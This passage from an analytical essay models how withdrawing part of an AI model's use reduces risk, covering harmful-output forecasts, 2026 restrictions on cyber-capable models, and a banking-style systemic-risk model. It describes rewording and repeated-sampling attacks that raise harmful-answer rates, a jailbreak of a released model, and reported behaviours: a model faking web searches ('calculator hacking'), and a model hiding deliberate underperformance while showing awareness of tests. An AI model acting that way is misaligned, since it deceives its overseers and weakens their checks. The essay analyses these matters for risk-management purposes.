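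The expected number of harmful answers falls in proportion to use, so for harms that add up, the first 90% cut in use also cuts the expected harm by 90%.

A developer can do much better than random withdrawal if it can recognise the dangerous queries. Suppose that, in the example with s = 0.1, it refuses the 1,000 most dangerous of the million queries. The worst remaining query is then about as dangerous as the worst expected in a random sample of 1,000, because in both cases about 0.1% of the original queries are more dangerous. Refusing these 1,000 queries therefore reduces the worst-query risk to about 1%, as much as refusing 999,000 at random. Failures do seem to cluster in this way, at least in simple tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the details of school mathematics problems and found that a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates.

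### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores among the test queries, with a simpler log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. They ran the comparison on dangerous information and on misaligned actions. To test misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as a company might write for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

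| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 50 times | 230 times |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 19 times | 330 times |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| Misaligned actions: behaviour frequency | 11 times | 12,500 times |

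The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its forecasts were still off by a factor of 50 on average, which is a large error. For dangerous information, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. For the overall average to be so high, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, which makes large proportional errors more likely.

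Underestimating risk is more serious than overestimating it, because a developer that relied on an underestimate would withdraw too little. The extreme-value method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts about dangerous information and about 24% of those about misaligned actions. The log-normal model underestimated it in 72% of the forecasts about dangerous information. An unbiased method would underestimate the risk half the time, so the extreme-value forecasts tend to be cautious. A supervisor would still need a safety margin to allow for the forecasts that are too low.

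The main experiment used stand-ins for real harms. A "harmful output" was a specific sentence containing a relevant fact, or one keyword in that sentence, and knowing such a fact is far from enough to make a weapon. The researchers chose these outputs because they could calculate their probabilities directly. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and counted those that included the keyword. With up to 10,000 queries, the worst-query forecasts were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

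None of the forecasts covered more than about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, about twice the largest range they tested.

### The same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues studied the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed query. They gave five open models 313 openly harmful requests. For each request, they recorded the model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

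| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one attempt | Within 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would rate Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as equally safe and would miss nearly all the requests they eventually answered harmfully.

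With so many samples, even rare false alarms by the judge could greatly inflate the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests. But false alarms would also raise the figure for Olmo-3-7B, which is only 17.9%. Unless the judge was much less reliable on some models than others, it wrongly flagged fewer than one answer in 50,000, which could explain only a small part of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

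A limit on repeated attempts should work well against someone who keeps sending the same request. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the person has a 63% chance of getting one within 10,000 attempts but only a 1% chance within 100.

Users can also reword their requests. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of nearly every request, and some of these changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability rose from 1.4 in 10 million to 1.4 in 1,000. A user making 10,000 attempts with the original wording would have a 0.14% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If that user were cut to 1,000 attempts but found the better wording, the chance would rise to 75%.

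Jones and colleagues draw their test queries and later queries from the same source, so their forecasts do not account for this kind of adaptation. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust to the model. Angell and colleagues also assume a shared source when they use estimates from 30% of their paraphrases to predict the worst-case risk in the rest, and their predictions are fairly accurate.

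The choice of models is another limitation. Claude 3 and 3.5 are several generations old, and four of the five open models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Newer models may refuse harmful requests more reliably, but they can also give more useful help when they fail to refuse, so it is unclear whether the risk has risen or fallen.

### Rates in models that people use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports much newer figures from OpenAI's own products. The researchers took users' conversations with one ChatGPT model and had the next model write a new final answer. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. The researchers used these counts as forecasts and, after the new model's release, compared them with its behaviour in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3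 million conversations, covering models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

About 16 in every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers complied with requests about violent harm or related crimes. At that rate, a million answers would include about 160. To keep the chance of even one below 1%, OpenAI would have to cap the model at about 63 answers, which would be unreasonably strict for harms that are mostly limited.

The rates also changed with each new model. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 answers. OpenAI would have had to withdraw 70% of use to keep the total number of hateful answers the same. The rate then fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2, without any withdrawal. A withdrawn fraction that is correct for one model can therefore be badly wrong for its successor. The rates also varied considerably from week to week while a single model was in use.

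These forecasts were much more accurate than those for rare outputs. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a developer calculated a 90% withdrawal from an estimate off by up to that factor, the correct withdrawal would be between 85% and 93%. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate, which would make the correct withdrawal 99.5%.

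Outsiders can make similar but rougher estimates. When Williams and colleagues repeated their estimates using public chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. A regulator would therefore depend less on the company's data than the California DMV did on Cruise's, although the researchers checked the result only for OpenAI's models in ordinary chat.

All of these misbehaviours are common compared with a catastrophe. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues add that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The simulation would have about a 10% chance of including one. Even if extreme-value forecasts could extend OpenAI's limit a thousandfold, to one in 200 million, the catastrophe in the earlier example,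 at one in 100 billion uses, would still be 500 times rarer. The study also left out business customers and programs that use the model automatically, where some of the most dangerous uses might occur.

Other methods can estimate smaller probabilities. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a small probability into a chain of larger ones. They find the worst tenth of a sample, generate more queries like those, and repeat. Four such steps reach a probability of one in 10,000, and the researchers needed as few as 200 answers for an estimate. In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they measured only one behaviour, excessively long answers. The queries were also artificial, and the researchers warn that the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

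### A flaw that every copy shares

So far, each query has been a separate chance of harm. But all copies of a model have the same weights, so they may also share a dangerous flaw. Suppose there is a 1% probability that a model has one, and that a flawed model would cause an average of 50 catastrophes in a year of full use. Without the flaw, it would cause none. If the catastrophes of a flawed model happen independently of one another, the yearly chance of at least one after a withdrawal of λ is

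P = 0.01 × (1 − e^(−50(1−λ))).

The table compares this with independent failures that also add up to a 1% yearly risk at full use.

| Use withdrawn | Risk from independent failures | Risk from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.993% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.39% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.05% |

To bring the risk down to 0.1%, a developer must cut use by 90% in the independent case and by 99.8% in the shared-flaw case. After a 90% cut, a flawed model would still cause about five catastrophes a year, so it would almost certainly cause at least one.

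Using an average probability per query would hide the problem. Averaged over both possibilities, the model causes 0.5 catastrophes a year. A developer who put that average into the formula for independent uses would calculate a 39% risk at full use and a 4.9% risk after a 90% withdrawal. Both figures are too high, and the calculated benefit of the cut is not real.

Withdrawal reduces the expected number of catastrophes in proportion to the cut in use, so a 90% cut lowers it from 0.5 to 0.05. That is valuable if the catastrophes are separate disasters that society can survive. It is worth very little if the first one is irreversible, or if the developer would shut the model down after the first one. In the latter case, the main benefit of the cut is delay. A flawed model would cause its first catastrophe after about a week on average at full use, and after about ten weeks at a tenth of that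 use. The developer could use the extra time to look for the flaw.

Some catastrophic risks resemble independent failures. Many unrelated people might ask a model for dangerous help, and random variation in its answers might give each of them a small chance of getting past a refusal. An AI agent might also misread an unusual situation and take a destructive action it would not take elsewhere.

The shared-flaw description fits better when a model has acquired harmful goals in training or someone has hidden a backdoor in its weights. It also fits when the safeguards have a gap that, once found, attackers can exploit on every copy. Attackers can share the method, and a single remaining account may be enough to use it.

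A minor flaw of this kind has already reached ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared with that model, so all its users got the flaw at once. An automated check of simulated conversations would have found it before release because it was so common. A dangerous flaw, however, might appear only in rare circumstances, or only when the model does not detect that it is being tested.

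The latest tests cannot rule that out. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. For independent failures of the kind the simulation can catch, that would reduce the expected number of failures about as much as halving the model's use. But OpenAI also found the model harder to monitor, and when researchers instructed it to underperform in tests, it could do so undetected. Transformer, an AI news publication, quotes the evaluation group Apollo as warning that the model's awareness of tests makes its low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence "about the model's alignment or misalignment". The 1% in the example is a guess about whether a model is misaligned, and a developer cannot lower it by answering fewer queries.

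## Cyber-capable models released to selected users in 2026

Some AI models can find software flaws that human experts have missed, which can help defenders repair the flaws but also help attackers break in. So the US government and three developers restricted access to several models in 2026, mostly by limiting who could use them rather than how much people used them.

Concern grew in April, when Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws across every major operating system and web browser, and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, repeats that account. Anthropic also set up Project Glasswing, a coalition that could use the model for defence. According to Just Security, an online journal on law and security, the coalition had 11 founding partners, including Amazon Web Services and Apple.

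### From June to September

In June Anthropic released two successors, Fable 5 to all users and Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On 12 June, a few days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

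The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. In this case, someone had asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version, remained unavailable. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

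Also on 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview of its new model GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The Associated Press reported roughly 20 approved customers (O'Brien, 2026). The government approved them one by one, according to The Next Web (2026).

Google restricted access to three models between July and September 2026. In July it released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model for finding and repairing flaws, only to governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). In September it started the Fairwind Program, which offered a newer cyber model to selected defenders and had more than 650 partners at launch (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). At the end of that month, it gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to some Fairwind defenders but withheld it from the public to avoid misuse by hackers (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts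 access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get access next.

| Restriction | Who had access | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | No customers | National security, apparently because of a jailbreak |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers | Progress on the government's concerns |
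| GPT-5.6 Sol, from 26 June | About 20 approved customers | A government request, and uncertainty about new abilities |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from the end of September | Selected defenders and Google's own teams | Possible misuse by hackers |

Neither the companies nor the government published a probability of harm, a limit on harm or a fraction of use to withdraw. The nearest thing to a limit was OpenAI's "Cyber Critical" threshold, which a model crosses if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself, so it stayed below the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). A rule based only on that threshold would have allowed a full release.

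A fraction of full use would also have been hard to define for GPT-5.6 Sol and Argon. Neither model had ever had a public release, so their full use would have been a guess. By contrast, Fable 5 had already reached hundreds of millions of people, so Anthropic could withdraw its use.

### Who loses access

A single λ reduces everyone's access in the same proportion. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol and Argon instead amounted to a λ of 0 for approved users and 1 for everyone else. Treating users differently makes sense because they differ greatly in how much harm or good they might do. A hospital's security team may need such a model more than almost anyone, and a criminal is more dangerous with it than a student.

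The earlier condition for separate groups can be written with shares of use. Let w_g be group g's share of all use, and r_g the yearly risk if the whole service had users like those in group g. If the risks are small enough to add, then

remaining risk = w_1(1−λ_1)r_1 + w_2(1−λ_2)r_2 + …

If every λ_g is the same, the total risk falls by exactly that fraction. Otherwise the result depends on which groups lose access.

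Suppose a service has a million equally active users, 100 of whom are dangerous and account for all the risk. The developer could cut off half of the users at random, or use a screen that removes 1% of users, including 80% of the dangerous ones.

| | Random 50% cut | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Users removed | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless users removed | 499,950 | 9,920 |
| Dangerous users left | 50 | 20 |
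| Risk left | 50% | 20% |

To get the risk down to 20% with a random cut, the developer would have to remove 800,000 people.

The screen still removes 124 harmless users for every dangerous one, and those harmless users are unlikely to be a random sample. Security professionals ask a model to find flaws and test attacks, just as criminals do. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work for this reason. If the service has 20,000 security professionals and all 9,920 harmless users caught by the screen are among them, about half of them would lose access, and the screen would harm defence as much as the random cut.

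An approval list checks people before they get access. Google runs background checks on organisations that apply to Fairwind and lets them use its cyber models only for defence and research (Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*). But everyone Google has not yet approved has to wait, however harmless or useful their work is.

Approved users may also receive a more dangerous product. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google planned to give trusted defenders a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, because these would hinder their work. In the formula, λ_g is 0 for these defenders, but r_g rises. If the guardrails normally stop nine in ten harmful outputs, removing them multiplies r_g by ten. A group with 1% of the use would then carry 10% of the original risk if its members were as dangerous as the public. Approved users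 therefore have to be much safer than average, which is the purpose of the background checks.

The same calculation helps explain why the government allowed the more powerful Mythos 5 back before Fable 5. Even if each use of Mythos 5 were 100 times as risky as a use of Fable 5, its total risk would be lower with one ten-thousandth as many users.

The order of 12 June is harder to defend in these terms. It set λ at 1 for foreign nationals and 0 for Americans. Nationality is a poor guide to danger, because American criminals would have kept their access while hospitals and security firms abroad lost theirs. Anthropic also apparently had no reliable way to separate the two groups, so it had to apply the stricter λ to everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether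 they need controls that check users' nationality.

### When one account is enough

Adding up risks this way works if each dangerous user does a separate, limited amount of harm, but not if one attacker with one account can cause the whole catastrophe. Suppose that any capable attacker who keeps access will succeed, and that each attacker independently has a 50% chance of keeping access under the random cut and a 20% chance under the screen.

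| Capable attackers among the users | Chance that at least one keeps access: random 50% cut | Chance that at least one keeps access: screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 89% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With ten attackers, the screen reduces the expected number who keep access from ten to two, but a catastrophe is still 89% likely. To get that down to 1%, the screen would have to catch each attacker with a probability of 99.9%. I doubt that any

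 identity check is that reliable against a determined group.

An approval list has few attackers on it, but others can still gain access through an approved organisation. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. If each approved organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of letting a capable attacker in, the yearly chance of at least one such leak would be 2% with 20 organisations and 48% with 650. For this kind of harm, a supervisor should count organisations instead of queries, since an organisation that halves its queries may be just as easy to break into. To limit leaks, Google's terms for Fairwind partners allow only internal security teams to use the cyber models and require them to log in with phishing-resistant methods. Their employers must track their use and may not share or resell access.

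### Four uncertain factors

A harm limit suits most cybercrime, which consists of many separate thefts and frauds, but the harm is difficult to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, with expected yearly damage as the product of four factors:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

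Suppose 1,000 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If AI raises the number of criminals, the attempts per criminal and the success rate by 20% each, and the damage per success by 10%, the total becomes about $95 million. Withdrawing the AI system can prevent at most the additional $45 million, because the criminals could cause the original $50 million without it.

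The researchers first estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how the factors would change with a model's scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one of the nine scenarios, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To cover the scenarios at scale, the researchers used language models to play the experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Finally, a computer drew random values from the estimated ranges many times to produce a distribution of total harm for each scenario.

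The AI systems available at the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, and AI did not consistently help either amateurs or experts more. This makes restrictions harder to design, because no one group of users stands out as the one to exclude.

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probability of success. Their estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more certain about it, particularly for more capable AI. If the humans were right, a supervisor who relied on the simulated experts would scale back the use of the most capable models too little.

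Errors in the four factors also multiply. If each factor is too low by a factor of two, the product is too low by a factor of 16. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They hope that published estimates will help experts find where they disagree.

### An exposure term for each kind of release

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, add a term for access. They multiply the additional harm that AI causes under public access by an exposure scalar, s_r, for each release condition r:

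harm under condition r = s_r × harm under public access.

Public access through the developer's servers has an exposure of 1. If a restriction affects all attackers equally, s_r is 1−λ. Released weights get an exposure of 2, because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. That would correspond to a λ of −1, the opposite of a withdrawal.

Their main example is a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and divide this among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attackers, from amateurs to states. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. Public access to the model adds 20%, or 16 million attempts. If 12% of these succeed and each success causes $10,000 of damage, the additional harm is $19.2 billion. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 5,000 additional attempts,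 a 60% success rate and $4 million of damage per success, which adds $12 billion of harm. The success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts.

All ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with a limit of $1 billion, a figure they take from California's AI safety law. The harm-limit formula then gives

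λ = 1 − 1/67.9 ≈ 98.5%.

If the developer gave access only to customers it had checked, the estimated exposure would differ for each tier of attacker, because amateurs rarely pass identity checks while a state can pose as a legitimate company.

| Attackers | Harm under public access | Exposure with checked customers | Harm with checked customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (amateurs) | $26.40 billion | 0.1% | $0.03 billion |
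| Tier 2 | $23.25 billion | 0.5% | $0.12 billion |
| Tier 3 | $18.00 billion | 0.9% | $0.16 billion |
| Tier 4 | $0.24 billion | 4.5% | $0.01 billion |
| Tier 5 (states) | $0.01 billion | 9.0% | Under $0.01 billion |
| Total | $67.90 billion | 0.5% | $0.32 billion |

Checked access would meet the limit, but this depends on the assumed exposures. Anterola and colleagues have no sources for these values and call them targets for an audit. If the true exposures were a little over three times as high, checked access would exceed the limit too. The $500 billion estimate is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that range, the necessary withdrawal varies from about 93% to 99.3%. Public access exceeds the limit throughout the range, and this is the only result Anterola and colleagues claim strongly.

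The limit fits poorly because California's law concerns a single incident that causes over $1 billion of damage, whereas most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes. Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole nations, the closest to a catastrophe, contribute only about $10 million because their modelled chance of success is so low. A supervisor could ban these attacks entirely without visibly changing the total, so a separate limit on their probability would be more useful.

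The choice of baseline matters even more. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, and no model before 2026 had completed it. On these assumptions, older public models were already at about 50 times the $1 billion limit. If they stayed available, withdrawing the new model would prevent at most $18 billion of harm a year, and no value of λ for the new model could bring the total below the limit.

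### The cost of withdrawing defensive uses

Anterola and colleagues count only the harm that attackers do and set the benefit to defenders at zero. Let H be the yearly harm that attackers would do with full public access, and B the yearly harm that defenders would prevent with it. If attackers keep a fraction a of their use and defenders keep a fraction d, the net harm is

aH − dB.

A random cut makes a and d both equal to 1−λ, so the net harm becomes (1−λ)(H − B). A partial random cut is never the best choice. If H is larger than B, every additional cut reduces net harm, and a supervisor who wanted to minimize it would withdraw everything. If B is larger, every cut increases net harm.

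Selecting users can do better than cutting access at random because it can reduce attackers' harm by a larger share than it reduces the defensive benefit. Suppose that with full public access, attackers cause $67.9 billion of harm and defenders prevent $40 billion. The net harm is $27.9 billion, and a random 50% cut in access leaves about $14 billion. If checked access reduces the attackers' harm to $0.32 billion and preserves 30% of the defensive benefit, it prevents $11.7 billion more harm than it causes.

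The value of B is unknown. Anterola and colleagues test how much it might matter by assuming that defensive AI cancels some of the additional harm from the two lowest tiers of attackers. Cancelling half of that harm reduces the total to $43.1 billion, and cancelling all of it leaves about $18 billion, which is still far above the limit. But defenders could also use AI to stop crimes that would have happened even without AI. If they prevented just 14% of the $500 billion that cybercrime already costs, B would be larger than H, and a random cut would do more harm than good.

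A short list of defenders can preserve much of B when they work on widely used software, because everyone who installs a repair benefits from it. Flynn gives this as a reason for including core technology platforms in Fairwind. Argon has already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals around the world use. The flaw was exposing sensitive personal information, and earlier leading models had missed it. Zorz notes that Google did not say whether anyone had repaired it.

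Many organisations also have their own code and badly configured systems, which Amazon or Apple will never examine. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that every business that uses software needs to strengthen its defences soon, ideally within months. A list of 20 customers, or even 650, leaves out nearly all of these businesses. OpenAI similarly complained that the government's process for its own preview kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them.

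Google considers the delay useful because, Flynn argues, early access gives defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities. This advantage is temporary, as Chinese companies have repeatedly matched leading US models within months, Just Security points out. Restricting access therefore helps most if defenders repair flaws quickly while the restriction lasts. It does the most harm if it excludes the people who need to make those repairs.

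Critics of the June order also disputed that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. Anthropic said that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Stamos also works for an AI security company. Their argument against withdrawing Fable 5 alone is still strong, but it judges the model's risk relative to competitors' models, and every other developer could make the same comparison.

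Anthropic objected more broadly that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, companies would have to stop releasing new leading models. Such a rule is all-or-nothing, like the aviation rule on failures per flight-hour, and every current model would probably fail it. Anthropic does think the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

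Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access, with no law or oversight behind the decisions. This objection holds even if the models were as dangerous as officials feared. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress", according to O'Brien of the Associated Press. The government had not published what level of risk it would accept, so nobody outside the talks could tell how much more progress Anthropic needed to make.

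## Several developers at once: a model built for networks of banks

A supervisor that restricts one AI developer at a time may overlook the risk that other developers add and the use that shifts to them. Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when checking each bank separately proved a poor guide to the safety of the whole system. Hlavinová and colleagues therefore extended the intrinsic measure from a single holder to a system of institutions.

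### A set of vectors instead of one fraction

With d institutions there are d fractions, λ_1 to λ_d. Institution i sells a share λ_i of its assets and puts the proceeds into its own eligible asset. An aggregation function Λ then turns the d outcomes into a single number for the whole system, such as the amount that all the banks together pay to the public. Λ must not be constant, and it must never fall when an institution does better. The intrinsic measure of systemic risk is the set of all vectors that make this number acceptable:

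R(X) = {(λ_1, …, λ_d) in [0,1]^d : Λ(outcomes after the sales) is acceptable}.

If the set is empty, no combination of sales works. Hlavinová and colleagues compare this case to an infinite capital requirement.

Under the usual criteria, a single holder can always sell more than R and still pass. An institution in a system may not be able to. Suppose two institutions each hold assets priced at 48. The first institution's assets pay 100 in a boom and nothing in a slump, and the second's do the reverse. Together they always have 100, which passes a criterion that requires a total of at least 95. If the first institution sells half of its assets for cash, the total in a boom falls to 50 + 24 = 74, and the system fails. If both sell the same fraction, the total never falls below 96.

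Hlavinová and colleagues prove a general version of this for the usual criteria. If the institutions start from an acceptable vector and the system would also pass with everything sold, they can safely sell more as long as each sells the same share of what it has left. AI systems could offset one another in a similar way. If hospitals use one developer's model to defend against attacks that another developer's model makes easier, scaling back only the defensive model could make an acceptable pair unacceptable.

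### Banks that owe money to one another and to society

Hlavinová and colleagues tried out their measure on simulated banks, using a network model by Eisenberg and Noe. Each bank owes fixed sums to the other banks and to "society", which stands for everyone outside the banking system. A bank pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it pays out everything it has, and its creditors share this in proportion to their claims. If x_i is the value of bank i's assets at the later date, its total payment is

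p_i = min{total debts of bank i, x_i + payments from the other banks}.

The model applies λ only to assets. The original definition of R applies λ to net worth, so selling a third of a position also removes a third of the debt. But a real bank that sells a third of its loans still owes its depositors as much as before.

In the basic case, two banks owe each other 0.6 and each owes society 0.2, so a quarter of whatever a bank pays goes to society. Suppose the first bank has assets of 0.1 and the second has 0.2. The second could pay all its debts if the first paid in full, but the first would fall short even if the second paid in full. Solving both equations together, the first pays about 0.57 and the second about 0.63. Both banks default, and society receives 0.3 of the 0.4 they owe it.

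The aggregation function compares society's receipts with a minimum share β of its claims:

Λ = payments to society − β × debts to society.

The criterion is expected shortfall at the 5% level. The system passes if society receives at least a share β of what the banks owe it, on average over the worst 5% of outcomes. The paper does not give the value of β.

Each bank's assets follow a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 5, which has a mean of 0.286 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Their expected return is 15%. One unit of the eligible asset has the same expected payoff and a fifth of the variance, but it costs more, so its expected return is only 10%. A bank that switched completely to the eligible asset would reduce its expected assets by about 4% and their standard deviation by 57%.

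To compare partial sale with capital injections, the researchers simulated 100,000 scenarios for networks of four and 20 banks with uncorrelated assets. In the smaller network, each bank owed 0.6 to every other bank and 0.23 to society. In the larger one, these debts were 0.2 and 0.25. Either every bank sold the same fraction or every bank received the same amount of capital, in each case just enough for the system to pass.

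Partial sale did somewhat better for society. The worst outcome was milder, and the banks were more likely to repay a larger part of their debts to society. Payments also varied slightly less and were slightly higher on average, although Hlavinová and colleagues call this part of the analysis preliminary. They show the differences in histograms, without figures for their size. In a rough check, adding transaction costs of 0.5% and a 2.64% cost of borrowing the outside capital hardly changed the results.

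These results are encouraging, but the simulation omits the fall in prices that banks' sales would cause in a crisis. Hlavinová and colleagues leave such fire sales to later research. The model also treats debt repayment as society's only gain, so the results would not change if banks that sold assets lent less to households and businesses.

### Two AI developers under one limit

For AI developers, the simplest aggregation function adds up their risks. Suppose two developers have equal volumes of use, the first adds 0.6% to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, and the second adds 0.4%. The supervisor allows 0.5% in total. If risk falls in proportion to use, the acceptable vectors are those that satisfy

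0.6(1−λ_1) + 0.4(1−λ_2) ≤ 0.5.

An equal cut of 50% is enough. If only the first developer cuts its use, it must withdraw 83%. The second cannot meet the limit alone, because even its complete withdrawal leaves 0.6%.

If each developer had its own 0.5% limit, the first would withdraw 17% of its use, the second would withdraw nothing, and the combined risk would be 0.9%.

The inequality also assumes that withdrawn use disappears. If 70% of the first developer's withdrawn use moves to the second developer, at the second's lower risk rate, the total becomes

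0.6(1−λ_1) + 0.4(1 + 0.7λ_1) = 1 − 0.32λ_1.

Even if the first developer withdraws everything, the risk is still 0.68%. Complete withdrawal would meet the limit only if no more than a quarter of the first developer's use moved to the second developer. In general, if a share f of the withdrawn use moves from a system with risk r_1 to one with risk r_2, complete withdrawal lowers the total risk by r_1 − f × r_2. If f × r_2 is greater than r_1, the total rises, as it could when human drivers replaced robotaxis.

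The supervisor could prevent this by capping the second developer's use at its original level, and an 83% cut by the first would again be enough. But a cap works only on developers that the supervisor can control. Suppose 70% of the use that either developer withdraws moves to a third model that anyone can download, with the same risk rate as the second developer's. Even if both developers shut down completely, the risk is 2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.56%, so the set of acceptable vectors is empty.

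### Did users switch in 2026?

The best natural experiment so far is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from many companies. In the week Fable 5 was launched and withdrawn, Anthropic handled 20.7% of the tokens (the units of text that models process). Two weeks later its share was 17.6%. Over the same period, the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM family of models went from zero to 6.7%.

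The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. This is possible, but GLM-5.2 came out within days of the withdrawal at a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have gained users anyway. GLM also gained more than twice as much share as Anthropic lost. The post's starting share of zero for GLM looks wrong too, because its daily figures imply that an older GLM model had a share of between 1% and 2%.

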